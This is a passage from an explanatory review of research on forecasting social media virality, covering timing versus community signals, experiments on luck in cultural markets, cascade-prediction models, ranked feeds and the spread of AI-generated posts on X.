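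They then trained a model on one site and tested it on another. For each site, the table shows the accuracy of its own model and the lowest accuracy from a model trained on another site.

| Site tested | Timing: own model | Timing: worst outside model | Other information: own model | Other information: worst outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm | 80.6% | 78.0% | 62.1% | 52.3% |
| Flickr | 74.7% | 70.0% | 55.1% | 48.2% |
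| Goodreads | 71.9% | 69.7% | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| Twitter | 82.2% | 79.7% | 73.4% | 44.1% |

Timing models never lost more than five percentage points of accuracy when applied to a new site, even though a typical Flickr photo took one day to reach five adoptions and a typical Goodreads book took fifteen. Models based on other information often did no better than guessing on a new site. One of these, trained on Flickr, did worse than guessing on Twitter because the patterns it had learned were reversed there.

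Shulman and colleagues looked for these reversals by testing 25 non-timing features one at a time. For 12 of them, a higher value predicted more popularity on some sites and less on others. For example, dense connections among the first five adopters predicted more popularity on Flickr and less on Last.fm. Both results are plausible, because a close-knit group may be enthusiastic enough to spread an item further or may be the only people who care about it. A rule about adopters' connections may therefore fail on a new platform unless it is retrained. The finding doesn't directly refute Weng and colleagues, because none of the 25 features measured how adopters were distributed across communities.

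Timing may predict popularity partly because items that spread quickly at first have more time left to gain adoptions before the final count. Shulman and colleagues measured final popularity 28 days after an item's first adoption, or 10 days on Twitter. Half of the Goodreads books took 15 days or more to reach five adoptions, which left them at most 13 days to gain others. A book that reached five in two days had 26 days left. Even if it then gained readers at the same rate as a slower book, it would have more adoptions by day 28.

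### Newer evidence from memes and misinformation

Timing is still a standard input to forecasts. The model in *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (2026) uses the number of early reshares, the time between them and the ratio of late speed to early speed, among other features.

*Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* shows how the value of timing changes as a meme gets older. The study trained its models on memes posted up to 15 May 2025 and tested them on memes from the rest of the month. It measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.05, since roughly one meme in twenty counted as viral. After two hours, timing alone scored 0.54, information about the author and subreddit scored 0.35, and everything together scored 0.65.

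At 30 minutes, though, the author and subreddit accounted for about 60% of the signal that the full model used, and timing for only 18%. Timing overtook them at around three hours and reached 58% by seven hours. Speed is a noisy measure when a meme has few votes, so a forecaster who has to decide very early may do better with what is already known about the author and subreddit.

This test favours timing because the score that decides whether a meme is viral depends partly on how fast it rose, and the timing information includes how many votes the meme already has. The paper doesn't report separate results for AI-generated memes, so it can't show whether early speed predicts their virality in the same way.

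Early counts explain much less of the later growth of misinformation. Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, watched retweet cascades for 30 minutes and predicted how much more each would grow. They trained their models on some claims and tested them on 352 cascades from 59 other claims. The retweet count at 30 minutes explained about 31% of the variation in later growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Adding how evenly the retweets were spread across the levels of the cascade tree raised this to 32%, while adding how evenly they were spread over the half hour didn't help.

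The shape of the tree mattered more for cascades that were already active. Among the 97 with at least 15 tweets and retweets after half an hour, the count alone explained 25% of the variation, and adding both measures raised this to 40%. Depth may help here because a retweet of a retweet means the claim has interested someone beyond the original poster's followers. But the 97 cascades came from only 35 claims, and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from slightly below zero to 31 percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance.

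### Predicting popularity without explaining it

Shulman and colleagues call models like theirs "intellectually unsatisfying". Knowing how quickly a song reached five adoptions helps predict its popularity but doesn't explain why people liked it.

One possible explanation is that good songs attract people quickly at first and keep attracting them. Shulman and colleagues doubt that quality is the full explanation, because most research has found that an item's content only weakly predicts its popularity. Cheng and colleagues also found that timing was the best predictor of which of several uploads of the same photo would spread furthest.

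Another explanation is cumulative advantage, in which items become more popular because they are already popular. Sites show rising items to more people, some of whom adopt them, which makes the items rise further. If so, a model based on speed mostly captures this effect. When Shulman and colleagues compared only items that had reached five adoptions in about the same time, prediction accuracy fell below 65%, so they could say little about what else makes an item succeed.

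A forecaster can use early speed without knowing why it predicts popularity, as long as conditions stay the same. If it works because a site promotes whatever is rising, the forecast could fail when the site changes what it promotes. The forecast should still work after such a change if early speed reflects how much people like an item.

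## The view that virality is largely unpredictable

Cumulative advantage can make an item's success depend on who happens to find it first. To measure how much this chance matters, researchers would have to release the same items several times under identical conditions. They can't do that on a real platform, but a group of sociologists did it in a small market they built themselves.

### Eight versions of one music market

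In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by little-known bands that they could listen to, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs, started with no downloads and drew on the same pool of people.

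The researchers did this twice, each time with about 700 people per world and another 1,400 who saw no download counts. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, people in the worlds saw them listed from most to least downloaded, which made popularity harder to ignore. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that participants had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song in the first experiment and almost 50% in the second.

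Seeing the download counts made the songs' success more unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when a single song has them all. In the first experiment, it was 0.24 among people who saw no counts and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds where people saw them. In the second experiment, it was 0.19 without counts and between 0.45 and 0.56 with them.

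The counts also made success harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. Each song averaged only about 20 downloads per world, so some difference would arise by chance even without social influence. They therefore also compared random halves of the group that saw no counts. In both experiments, the worlds differed more than the halves did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, although the increase narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

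A song's appeal, measured by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts, still mattered. The most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In the second experiment, the song "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half of the ranking in six worlds and in the top half in the other two. Yet when Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over all eight worlds, the averages from the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. A song's average rank was therefore quite predictable, even though its rank in any one world was not.

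A real platform shows only one outcome, while Salganik and Watts's experiments ran the same music market in several separate "worlds". They calculated how much knowing every song's appeal in advance would reduce a forecaster's error, compared with guessing that all 48 songs would do equally well. The reduction was only 16% in the second experiment, but 38% in a third experiment with 2,930 participants who were older and more international. These participants listened to about twice as many songs each, which may have kept good songs from being overlooked. Results from one group's worlds were useless for predicting results in the other's, reducing the error by 2% in one direction and increasing it by 3% in the other.

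Even false early popularity can produce success. *Leading the Herd Astray* tested this in a later experiment with 12,207 participants by reversing the popularity ranking, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

The music market was much simpler than a social network, with no followers or communities and only 48 songs to choose from. Among people who saw no download counts, downloads were spread fairly evenly across songs. This suggests that the songs were close in appeal, which may have left more room for luck than there is among posts on a real platform. But Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and media attention add to it. The experiment didn't test whether the first downloads in a world could predict that world's most popular songs, which is what someone watching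 early adopters would need to know.

### Picking influential accounts in advance

A forecaster who can't predict a post's spread from its content might be able to predict it from who posts it. Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Everyone's an Influencer* on 74 million cascades of links that 1.6 million Twitter users started over two months in 2009. They used each user's record in the first month to predict the average size of their cascades in the second.

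Only a user's follower count and how often those followers had reposted the user's earlier links helped the model predict cascade size. It predicted the largest cascades for users with more than about 1,870 followers who had reposted their earlier links at least 6.2 times on average. Even these users could expect only about 8.7 further posts per link.

As in the music market, averages were much easier to predict than individual cases. When Bakshy and colleagues grouped users with similar records, their model explained 98% of the variation in the group averages but only 34% of the variation among individual users. Large cascades usually start with popular users who have succeeded before, but such cascades are so rare that most of these users don't start one.

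Bakshy and colleagues therefore advise marketers to spread their money over many accounts instead of looking for a few exceptional ones. The same reasoning applies to a safety team that watches a list of influential accounts. The team would know which accounts are more likely to start large cascades, but not which of their posts will do so.

The researchers also checked whether knowing the content would help predict how far a link would spread. They paid people to rate a sample of links for how interesting they were, how positive they made the reader feel and whether the reader would share them, and got usable ratings for 795 links. Links with higher ratings spread further on average, but adding the ratings to the model didn't help it explain more of the variation.

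### Missing information or chance

A forecast can fail because the forecaster lacks information, which better data could fix, or because the outcome depends on chance, which no data could fix. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to separate the two. They call everything stable about an item and its poster "skill", and everything else "luck". If a forecaster knew an item's skill q exactly, the share of the variance in success S that the forecast could explain would be

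R² = 1 − E[Var(S | q)] / Var(S)

The fraction compares how much success varies among items of equal skill with how much it varies overall. Suppose two low-skill videos end with 10 and 30 shares, and two high-skill videos end with 50 and 70. The best possible forecasts are 20 for the low-skill pair and 60 for the high-skill pair. The variance is 500 across all four videos but 100 within each pair, so R² is 0.8. The remaining 20% of the variance is luck, and learning more about the videos wouldn't reduce it.

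Nobody can observe skill directly, so Martin and colleagues approximated it with as much data as they could get. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language sites. They trained models on the first three weeks of tweets, then predicted how many retweets each tweet from the last week would get. The figure of less than half that Shulman and colleagues cite for forecasts made before posting comes from this work.

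Information about the content, including how earlier tweets of the same link had performed, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as follower count and account age, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on the user's past tweets raised the R² to 0.42. The best result was 0.48, on the 183 million tweets for which Martin and colleagues had complete information.

The user's past record alone predicted almost as well as all the information combined. Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that more data wouldn't help much and that a good deal of the unexplained variance is chance. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because all their measures could have missed the same thing. For example, they knew a link's website, subject category and probable topic, but not whether the page was funny or shocking.

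A current language model could read the page and judge that, so it might well improve on 0.05, but there are two reasons to doubt that the improvement would be large. Human ratings of interest and feeling did not improve the predictions of Bakshy and colleagues' model, although the sample was small, at 795 links. In the music market, even a perfect measure of how much the same kind of listener liked each song removed only 16% to 38% of the error.

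Martin and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew everything in advance. They built a network of seven million accounts, with follower counts distributed roughly as on Twitter, and simulated eight billion cascades on it. Each item had a reproduction number, the average number of new adoptions caused by each adoption. They could start the same item from the same account a thousand times, so any differences between those runs had to be luck.

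When every item had the same reproduction number, set to produce cascades about as large as Twitter's, the best possible forecast had an R² of 0.93. Only the starting account differed between cascades, so knowing that account was nearly enough to predict a cascade's size. When reproduction numbers varied by 15% around an average of 0.2, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each item's number exactly. Martin and colleagues think this is because more contagious items produce larger cascades, whose sizes vary more from run to run.

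Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge also made predictions much less accurate. With an average reproduction number of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in estimating the reproduction number rose from 20% to 30%. Real forecasters face both problems at once, so Martin and colleagues conclude that the practical limit on R² is probably close to the 0.48 they achieved on Twitter.

Ormerod and Evans (2011), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, simulated cascades in which people follow a threshold rule, switching only when enough of their contacts have. Information available before a cascade started explained 32% of the variation in cascade size on random networks, 40% on small-world networks, which combine local clusters with a few long ties, and 46% on scale-free networks, where a few accounts have a great many links. These figures come from a fairly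 simple regression, so a better model might explain more. Luck could matter most near a tipping point, the share of initial adopters above which a cascade jumps from small to network-wide, and this may also be true of AI agents.

R² is based on squared errors, so a few very large cascades can dominate it, and an R² of 0.48 doesn't mean that a forecaster would miss half of all viral posts. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a different task, such as naming the most popular cascades in advance, might have different limits.

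### Many uploads of the same photo

All these limits apply to forecasts made before anyone has shared the item. Once a video has fifty shares, some of its good or bad luck has already happened, and a forecaster can see the effects.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether this is enough, using 983 photos that different people and pages had uploaded to Facebook separately, setting off 38,073 cascades of reshares. As in the music market, the same item was far more popular in some cases than in others. Typically one or a few uploads of a photo got most of its reshares, and the Gini coefficient averaged 0.787. The researchers then took ten random cascades of each photo and had a model predict which would grow largest, based on how each had begun. It was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When it was wrong, it ranked the largest cascade around third on average.

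Useful forecasts are therefore possible even when copies of the same item differ widely, as long as the forecaster can watch the copies start to spread. Timing was again the most informative sign.

However, the Facebook uploads differed more than the worlds in the music market did, because they came from accounts with different audiences and at different times. Among photos uploaded at least ten times, the largest cascade was twice as likely to come from the first fifth of uploads as from the last fifth, possibly because many people had already seen the photo by then. Some of the apparent luck in these cascades therefore reflects differences in circumstances, which a model can learn to recognise. The test also involved predicting only which copy would have the largest cascade, not how large it would become. Even after a cascade has started, forecasts of its size leave much unexplained, as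 Gupta and colleagues found with misinformation.

Cheng and colleagues' result doesn't help with forecasts made before posting. Martin and colleagues argue that people usually mean this kind of forecast when they talk about prediction, because someone could learn how to make a hit only from a forecast of this kind. A forecast from early shares amounts to "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today". That is enough for a safety team choosing which harmful video to review next, but not for a team that has to decide before release which of an AI model's outputs would spread. Shulman and colleagues mention a partial exception: tweets and searches about a film before its release can help predict its success, though most posts by ordinary users have no such advance publicity.

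### How long to wait

Cheng and colleagues took photos that had received at least 100 reshares and predicted, from the earliest reshares, whether each photo would pass the group's median final number of reshares. Accuracy rose in a straight line as the model saw more reshares, all the way to 100. They found no "sweet spot" at which a small number of reshares gave most of the benefit, so the results gave forecasters no obvious moment to act.

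Some of that improvement comes from having less left to predict, since a photo that already has 100 reshares is closer to the median than one with ten. But more evidence also helps when the target is always double the current count. It was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten.

Early reshares were least informative for the largest cascades. Given the same number of early reshares, the model was much worse at identifying which photos would grow large among those with 1,000 to 2,000 reshares than among those with 100 to 200. A harmful video that will reach millions may therefore look much like one that will stop in the thousands early on, and false alarms will be common because so few videos reach millions.

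Waiting also makes a forecast less useful. If a harmful video would end with 10,000 shares, a team that stops it at 100 prevents 9,900 of them, while a team that waits until 5,000 prevents only 5,000. A fast-spreading video may go from 100 shares to 5,000 in minutes. Because accuracy does not level off at any point, the team has to choose when to act by weighing the harm of further spread against the harm of suppressing a video that would have faded by itself.

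## Why the studies disagree about early popularity, and what ranked feeds change

Weng and colleagues found that early popularity was a poor predictor of later success, while Szabo and Huberman forecast votes on Digg almost entirely from early popularity. Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers set up the prediction task.

### Fixed counts and fixed times

To test an early sign of virality, researchers can track an item until it reaches a set number of adoptions or a set age. The early count reflects speed only if they stop at a set age. Weng and colleagues stopped at fifty tweets in their 2013 test, so "early popularity" meant only how many people had posted those tweets and how many contacts those people might reach next.

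The main studies made this choice and several others differently:

| Study | Items | Forecast made after | Success means | Strongest sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, 2013 | Hashtags | 50 tweets | Top 30%, 20% or 10% | Community features (speed not tested) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Facebook photos | 5 reshares | Top half | Timing |
| Shulman and colleagues, main test | Songs, photos, books, links | 5 adoptions | Top half | Timing |
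| Szabo and Huberman | Digg stories, YouTube videos | A set age | Exact final count | Early count |
| Colbaugh and Glass | Memes on blogs | 24 or 48 hours | Successful or not, in equal numbers | Community dispersion, then posting rate |

Researchers agree about timing more than the dispute suggests. Shulman and colleagues reviewed ten studies and found that all five that had tried timing found it useful. The other five, including the 2013 hashtag test, hadn't tried it.

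However, some of the disagreement is real. Weng and colleagues' 2014 follow-up included the pattern of adoptions over time, and community features still predicted success better. Differences in the task may also explain part of this disagreement.

One difference between the studies is how they define success. To predict which items will finish in the top half, a model mainly has to recognise those that are about to stall, and a slow start is a good clue. To find the top 10%, it also has to tell the biggest hits from items that are merely doing well. A hashtag that one group of fans takes up within an hour may at first spread as fast as one with broad appeal, but a model could distinguish the two by the communities their users come from. The cut-off matters a great deal because popularity is very uneven. Zhou and colleagues report that in one Twitter dataset, more than 92.8% of tweets had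 ten retweets or fewer and only 0.114% had a thousand or more.

The number of early adoptions also matters. Five adopters can come from at most five communities, so the entropy of their distribution across communities can't exceed 2.32 bits. For fifty adopters, the limit is 5.64 bits. Community measures therefore have a much narrower range after five adoptions than after fifty, which limits how well they can distinguish items. The time to the fifth adoption, however, can range from seconds to weeks.

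Similar differences may explain why studies disagree about how connections among early adopters relate to popularity. Shulman and colleagues cite a Digg study that linked popularity to sparse connections among early adopters, and a Twitter study that linked it to either very sparse or very dense connections. The Digg result was based on ten early adopters and the Twitter result on one or two thousand.

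The way a study defines success can even favour a particular early sign. For example, *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty, 2025) includes a meme's speed in its measure of virality, which favours timing as a predictor.

### Comparing items that grew at the same pace

In a second test, Shulman and colleagues removed differences in speed by choosing items that had exactly five adoptions at the end of a set period. They then predicted which items would be above the median on day 28. The period was the median time that items on each site took to reach five adoptions: one day on Flickr, seven days on Last.fm and fifteen on Goodreads. They left out Twitter because too few links met both conditions.

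Accuracy fell below 65% on all three sites, even when the model used all the available information. In the main test, it had been 81% on Last.fm. Most of the remaining predictive power came from information other than timing, such as who the early adopters were and how they were connected. This information predicted popularity slightly better than in the main test, but still not very well.

The drop in accuracy probably overstates how much forecasters depend on speed. The test included only photos with exactly five favourites at the end of the day, so it excluded a photo that got five in its first hour and forty by the end of the day. Matching items this way removes the fastest ones, which are often those a forecaster most wants to find. The remaining items are more alike, which makes them harder to rank by any method.

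The test also didn't include Weng and colleagues' measures, so it doesn't show how well they would work among items that spread at the same speed. A direct test would compare hashtags that reached fifty tweets in about the same time and check whether community features still picked out the top 10%.

Shulman and colleagues also suggest predicting how quickly an item will spread at first, instead of its final popularity. If forecasters can learn most of what can be known about an item's future from its early speed, the more interesting problem is why some items start fast.

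### What a weak signal can mean

Early counts do predict final popularity in Weng and colleagues' own hashtag data if hashtags are compared at the same age. Zhou and colleagues calculated the correlation between early and final popularity at different ages for those hashtags, Weibo posts and physics papers (measured by citations). The correlation rose with age in all three.

Part of that rise occurs because the final count includes the early adoptions. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the average Weibo post had 56 reposts after an hour and 118 after a day, so nearly half of the day's reposts came in the first hour. The average hashtag had 21 adoptions after a day and 118 after sixteen days, which left much more to predict. A forecaster can remove the overlap by predicting only the additional growth, as Gupta and colleagues did with misinformation.

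Calling early popularity a weak signal can therefore mean that, once a hashtag has reached fifty tweets, knowing how many people posted it or how many contacts they have does little to help predict its success. If the 2014 result holds more widely, it can also mean that community features predict a hashtag's success better than the timing of its adoptions does.

But it can't mean that two hashtags of the same age have similar prospects if one has ten times as many tweets. It also doesn't give a safety team a reason to ignore how quickly people are sharing a harmful video.

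### How deep-learning models read a cascade

Most of the models discussed so far use measures that researchers chose in advance, such as the number of communities or the time to the fifth share. Li, Ma and colleagues (2016) objected in *DeepCas* that these choices are often arbitrary. For example, a researcher who wants to count communities has to pick one of hundreds of algorithms for finding them. Li and colleagues instead trained a neural network to learn which features matter from the cascade itself.

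DeepCas treats a cascade like a document. It starts with the accounts that have shared an item and the links between them. It then samples 200 sequences of ten accounts, using random walks that follow these links and occasionally jump to another part of the cascade. The model treats each account as a word and each sequence as a sentence.

The model represents each account as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it adjusts during training to improve its forecasts. A recurrent network then processes each sequence one step at a time, forwards and backwards, while keeping a running summary. An attention mechanism learns how much weight to give the different sequences and the positions within them. The model combines the results into a single description of the cascade and uses it to predict how many more people will share the item.

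Li and colleagues left out the times of the shares because these aren't always available and because they considered predicting a trend from its own past a standard problem. On tweets and scientific papers, their model, DeepCas, outperformed eight other methods, which also had no timing information. A simple linear model with hand-picked features also did reasonably well and beat several of the more elaborate methods. Feeding the same features into a deep network didn't always improve the results.

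DeepCas also appears to have learned something about communities, though it wasn't explicitly trained to identify them. Li and colleagues plotted its internal descriptions of cascades and found that cascades with similar numbers of communities lay close together. Cascades with more communities also tended to grow more. This is consistent with Weng and colleagues' view, but Li and colleagues compared cascades after a fixed number of days, so the ones with more communities may already have been larger.

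Later models usually include timing again. *On Your Mark, Get Set, Predict!* (2024) describes a common design in which one part of the model encodes how the sharers are connected and another processes the shares in order. DeepHawkes, for example, processes the paths along which an item spread and gives less weight to older shares.

Some recent models are built on systems designed for other purposes. *AutoCas* (2025) turns a cascade into a sequence of tokens, the units that language models read, and uses a language model to continue it. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* describes a predictor based on models designed for tables of data. On two datasets, its error was 2% to 13% lower than that of the best competing methods, a fairly modest improvement.

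### Testing the newer models again

Researchers often test these models by randomly splitting cascades into a training set and a test set, as *AutoCas* does. The training data can then include cascades from the same period as the test data or later, as in the 2013 hashtag forecast. This problem is called leakage. For example, if a big football match drives up sharing one evening, a model may learn this from other posts that evening.

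*From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with random splits and again with a split by date. For citations of physics papers, the models' errors were 38% to 151% higher when the test data came from a later period. CasFlow had the lowest error with the random split but the fifth-lowest with the split by date.

On the hashtag data that Weng and colleagues collected in 2012, however, six of the seven models did slightly better with the split by date, and their errors were up to 8% lower. This eases the concern about Weng and colleagues' 2013 forecast, although Peng and colleagues didn't rerun that model.

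The two tests also differ in how they track items, which makes the size of any leakage hard to judge. With the random split, Peng and colleagues tracked each item for a set time from its start. With the split by date, they tracked every item over the same calendar periods, so the data included older items that were still active. This difference could explain part of the higher errors for physics papers.

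Splitting the data by date also shows how quickly the set of active users can change. In the hashtag data, an average of only about 16% of the users active in at least one of two successive two-day periods were active in both. A model that relies on identifying particular accounts will therefore often be applied to accounts that were not in its training data.

CasTemp, a small model built by Peng and colleagues, was the most accurate on all four of their datasets when they split the data by date. It gives more weight to recent shares and also takes into account other items that the same people are sharing. On hashtags, its error was only about 2% lower than the next best model's, but it trained about 140 times faster than the fastest competitor. A team that often updates its forecasts may care more about the faster training than the small gain in accuracy.

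Simple models also did well in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which compared predictions of how discussions on Bluesky and Reddit would grow. Its cascades consist of replies, not reshares. One target was a discussion's maximum width, the largest number of posts at any level of the reply tree. A basic neural network using summaries of the post and its early replies predicted this width with an average error of about 0.78, compared with 1.20 for DeepCas.

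DeepCas had no information about timing or text, so that result doesn't show that the structure of a discussion is useless. Sahu and colleagues' model, which used structure, timing and text, had the lowest average error, 0.67. They then removed one kind of information at a time and tested the model on two Reddit communities. Without timing, the error was 18.7% higher for a discussion's size and 21% higher for the number of people who took part. Without text, the error was 16.5% higher for the number of likes or upvotes the original post would get, but only slightly higher for measures of the discussion's size and shape.

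The best early sign therefore depends partly on which kind of popularity a forecaster wants to predict. A post can start a big argument without getting many likes, and a safety team would probably care about the argument as well. Studies that count likes could disagree about timing with those that count replies or shares, even if both are right about their own data.

Sahu and colleagues also trained a single model on data from both platforms, which made forecasts more accurate on Reddit but slightly less accurate on Bluesky. Shulman and colleagues had found that models based only on timing worked almost as well on a new site as on the site they were trained on. A model that also uses text and the structure of replies may need more data from the site where it will be used.

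On Bluesky, the language models in the comparison did worse than Sahu and colleagues' model on every measure. Their errors were highest when they forecast without examples. Showing them four earlier discussions that began with similar posts helped, especially when few replies had arrived. Training them on past discussions worked better once more replies had arrived. Understanding a post's content evidently wasn't enough for these models to predict its popularity well.

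Sahu and colleagues' model made much more accurate predictions once it had seen early replies. In the Reddit community r/Futurology, its error for maximum width was 1.58 when it saw only the original post and 0.37 after three hours, when only about 16% of the eventual comments had arrived. The later test excluded discussions that had already finished, so the two errors don't cover the same set of discussions.

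### When the feed chooses the audience

In 2012, people on Twitter mostly saw posts from accounts they followed, so a map of who followed whom gave a fair idea of who might see a hashtag next. TikTok, Instagram Reels and X's "For You" tab use a *ranked feed*, in which the platform's algorithm chooses the posts, including some from accounts the user doesn't follow. A video can therefore reach millions of people who have never heard of the person who posted it.

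Ranked feeds predict which posts each user will watch, like or share, partly from the reactions of earlier viewers. Early popularity can cause later popularity, because a video that does well with its first viewers may be shown to more people. On a follower network, early shares also bring new viewers, but those viewers are followers of the people who shared.

Suppose a platform shows each new video to 200 people, and shows it to another 2,000 if at least 20 of them like it. Two people upload the same video, which 10% of viewers like on average. By chance, one copy gets 23 likes from its first 200 viewers and the other gets 17. The first copy then gets about 200 more likes, while the second stays at 17. If this happened with many copies, early likes would look like an excellent predictor of success even though every copy was equally appealing.

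Real systems are more complicated than this, but the music-market experiments support the basic mechanism, since even a false ranking could make songs popular. Everyone in each experimental world saw the same list, so the experiments can't show how large the effect is on a feed that differs for each user.

Shulman and colleagues acknowledge that featuring some items "surely affects" the final popularity of both those items and the rest. They assume that forecasts based on very early activity mostly avoid this effect. That assumption is less likely to hold on a ranked feed, because the algorithm may already have chosen most of the first few hundred viewers.

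Early speed can still predict spread on a ranked feed. Facebook was already ranking its News Feed when Cheng and colleagues collected their photos in 2013, and timing was the best predictor of which photos would keep spreading. Most posts on that feed, though, came from friends or from pages the user had chosen to follow. If a platform rewards early engagement more strongly, speed could become an even better predictor of spread but a worse measure of how much people like the item. The reward also gives people a reason to buy or fake early engagement.

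Ranked feeds may make spread across communities harder to interpret. Suppose 50 people share a harmful video, and 45 of them are football fans. On a follower network, this could suggest that the video appeals mainly to football fans. But if a ranked feed showed it to 9,000 football fans and 1,000 other people, 0.5% of each group shared it, so it appealed equally to both, and most of the sharers were football fans only because the platform showed it mostly to football fans.

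A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake, because a feed that tests every new video on a wide variety of people would give even a dull video sharers from many communities. To use Weng and colleagues' measures on such a feed, the forecaster would need to know how many people in each community had seen the video and compare the communities' sharing rates.

Models that estimate exposure from follower counts have a similar problem. In the earlier example of Zhao and colleagues' method, fifty shares among 8,000 followers who had time to react gave an infectiousness of 0.625%. If a ranked feed had also shown the video to 92,000 other people, the true rate would be 0.05%. The video would be far less contagious than it appeared, but it could still reach a huge audience if the feed kept recommending it.

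Platforms can correct for this because they record who sees each video. They can compare videos after the same number of views, or show some videos to randomly chosen users to measure how people respond when the ranking hasn't selected the audience. Outsiders can usually see only public counts of views, likes and shares. They can measure how quickly these rise, but can't easily tell whether a video is spreading because people want to pass it on or because the algorithm is showing it to more people.

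## Whether AI-generated content spreads differently

Most of the evidence on early adopters comes from human-made content, often from before modern image generators existed. Researchers have since compared AI-generated posts with other posts on X, TikTok, Reddit and LinkedIn, and have mostly found that the AI-generated ones get slightly more attention. But no study appears to have tested whether an AI-generated item spreads further when its first sharers come from many communities, or cleanly tested whether its early speed predicts how far it spreads. Forecasters still have to rely on patterns found in human-made content, which may not hold if AI-generated content spreads differently.

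### How often AI images and videos go viral on X

X's Community Notes programme lets volunteers add corrective notes to misleading posts. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses five years of these notes to build a dataset called CONVEX. It has about 66,000 image entries and 86,000 video entries, each pairing a note with the post it criticises. The researchers sorted the posts into real media with misleading captions, edited media and AI-generated media. About 16% of the image entries and 13% of the video entries were AI-generated. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the AI labels for images and 87% of those for videos.

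They added up each post's reposts, likes and replies, and counted a post as viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month among posts of the same medium. They then calculated a virality share for each type of post:

V = P(type | viral) / P(type)

The top of the fraction is the type's share of viral posts, and the bottom is its share of all posts in the dataset. A value of 1 means that the type goes viral as often as the average post. These are the averages over all months:

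| | AI-generated | Edited | Misleading caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1.56 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Videos | 1.25 | 1.13 | 0.97 |

By Bayes' rule, the virality share also equals a type's chance of going viral divided by the chance for all posts, which is 1% by definition. About 1.56% of AI images and 1.25% of AI videos therefore reached the top 1% of posts.

Knowing that an image is AI-generated therefore helps very little in predicting whether it will go viral. Out of 10,000 images like those in CONVEX, about 1,630 would be AI-generated and 100 would go viral, about 25 of them AI-generated. Predicting that every AI image will go viral would have a precision of 1.6%, a recall of 25% and an AUC of about 0.55, which is barely better than guessing.

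The monthly numbers behind these averages are also small. CONVEX has very roughly 2,000 image posts a month, so only about 20 count as viral. If AI images did no better than average, about three of those 20 would be AI-generated, but about five were. With so few viral posts, the ratio varies a lot from month to month. Chrysidis and colleagues still found it above 1 in most months, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

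### Many likes, fewer reposts and replies

AI-generated posts also drew a different mix of reactions. Chrysidis and colleagues measured this with an engagement index:

E = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2 × z(likes)

Each z is the number of standard deviations a post is above or below that month's average, after taking logarithms to reduce the influence of huge counts. A post that is one standard deviation above average on all three measures scores 0. A post that is one standard deviation above average on likes and average on the other two scores −2. AI-generated posts typically scored lower than posts with misleading captions, for both images and videos, so likes made up more of the response to them. This may be because people press "like" on a striking fake picture without having anything to argue about.

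If AI-generated posts draw more likes but fewer reshares, forecasters who rely on reshares could miss them. Suppose an AI image gets 9,500 likes and 500 reposts, while a photo with a false caption gets 7,000 likes and 3,000 reposts. Both have 10,000 reactions, but the photo's reshare tree is six times as large. Likes don't add to the tree, though a ranked feed may show the image to more people because of them. The AI image would also take longer to reach fifty reposts, which would delay a forecaster who waits for the first fifty sharers before counting how many communities they belong to.

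The preference for likes also affects the virality share, because likes greatly outnumber reposts. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, including 6,024 with AI-generated content. The posts had 823 million likes and 115 million reposts, about seven likes per repost. If the ratio is similar in CONVEX, "viral" there mostly means "heavily liked", and the advantage of AI images might shrink if only reposts counted.

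Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated posts got 48% more likes than other misleading posts but only 17% more reposts. They then adjusted for each post's topic and tone, whether it had an image or video, the poster's follower count and several other factors. The advantage fell to 19.3% for likes but hardly changed for reposts, at 15.9%. Most of the extra likes therefore seem to come from what AI-generated posts are about and who posts them. For example, AI-generated posts were nearly twice as likely as other misleading posts to be about entertainment.

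After the same adjustments, AI-generated posts had 12.3% more views. Dividing the repost figure by the view figure suggests that they got only about 3% more reposts per view. This calculation is rough, because the two figures come from separate models and reposts also bring in views. Still, the extra reposts are weak evidence that people are keener to repost AI-generated posts, since X's algorithm may have shown those posts to more people.

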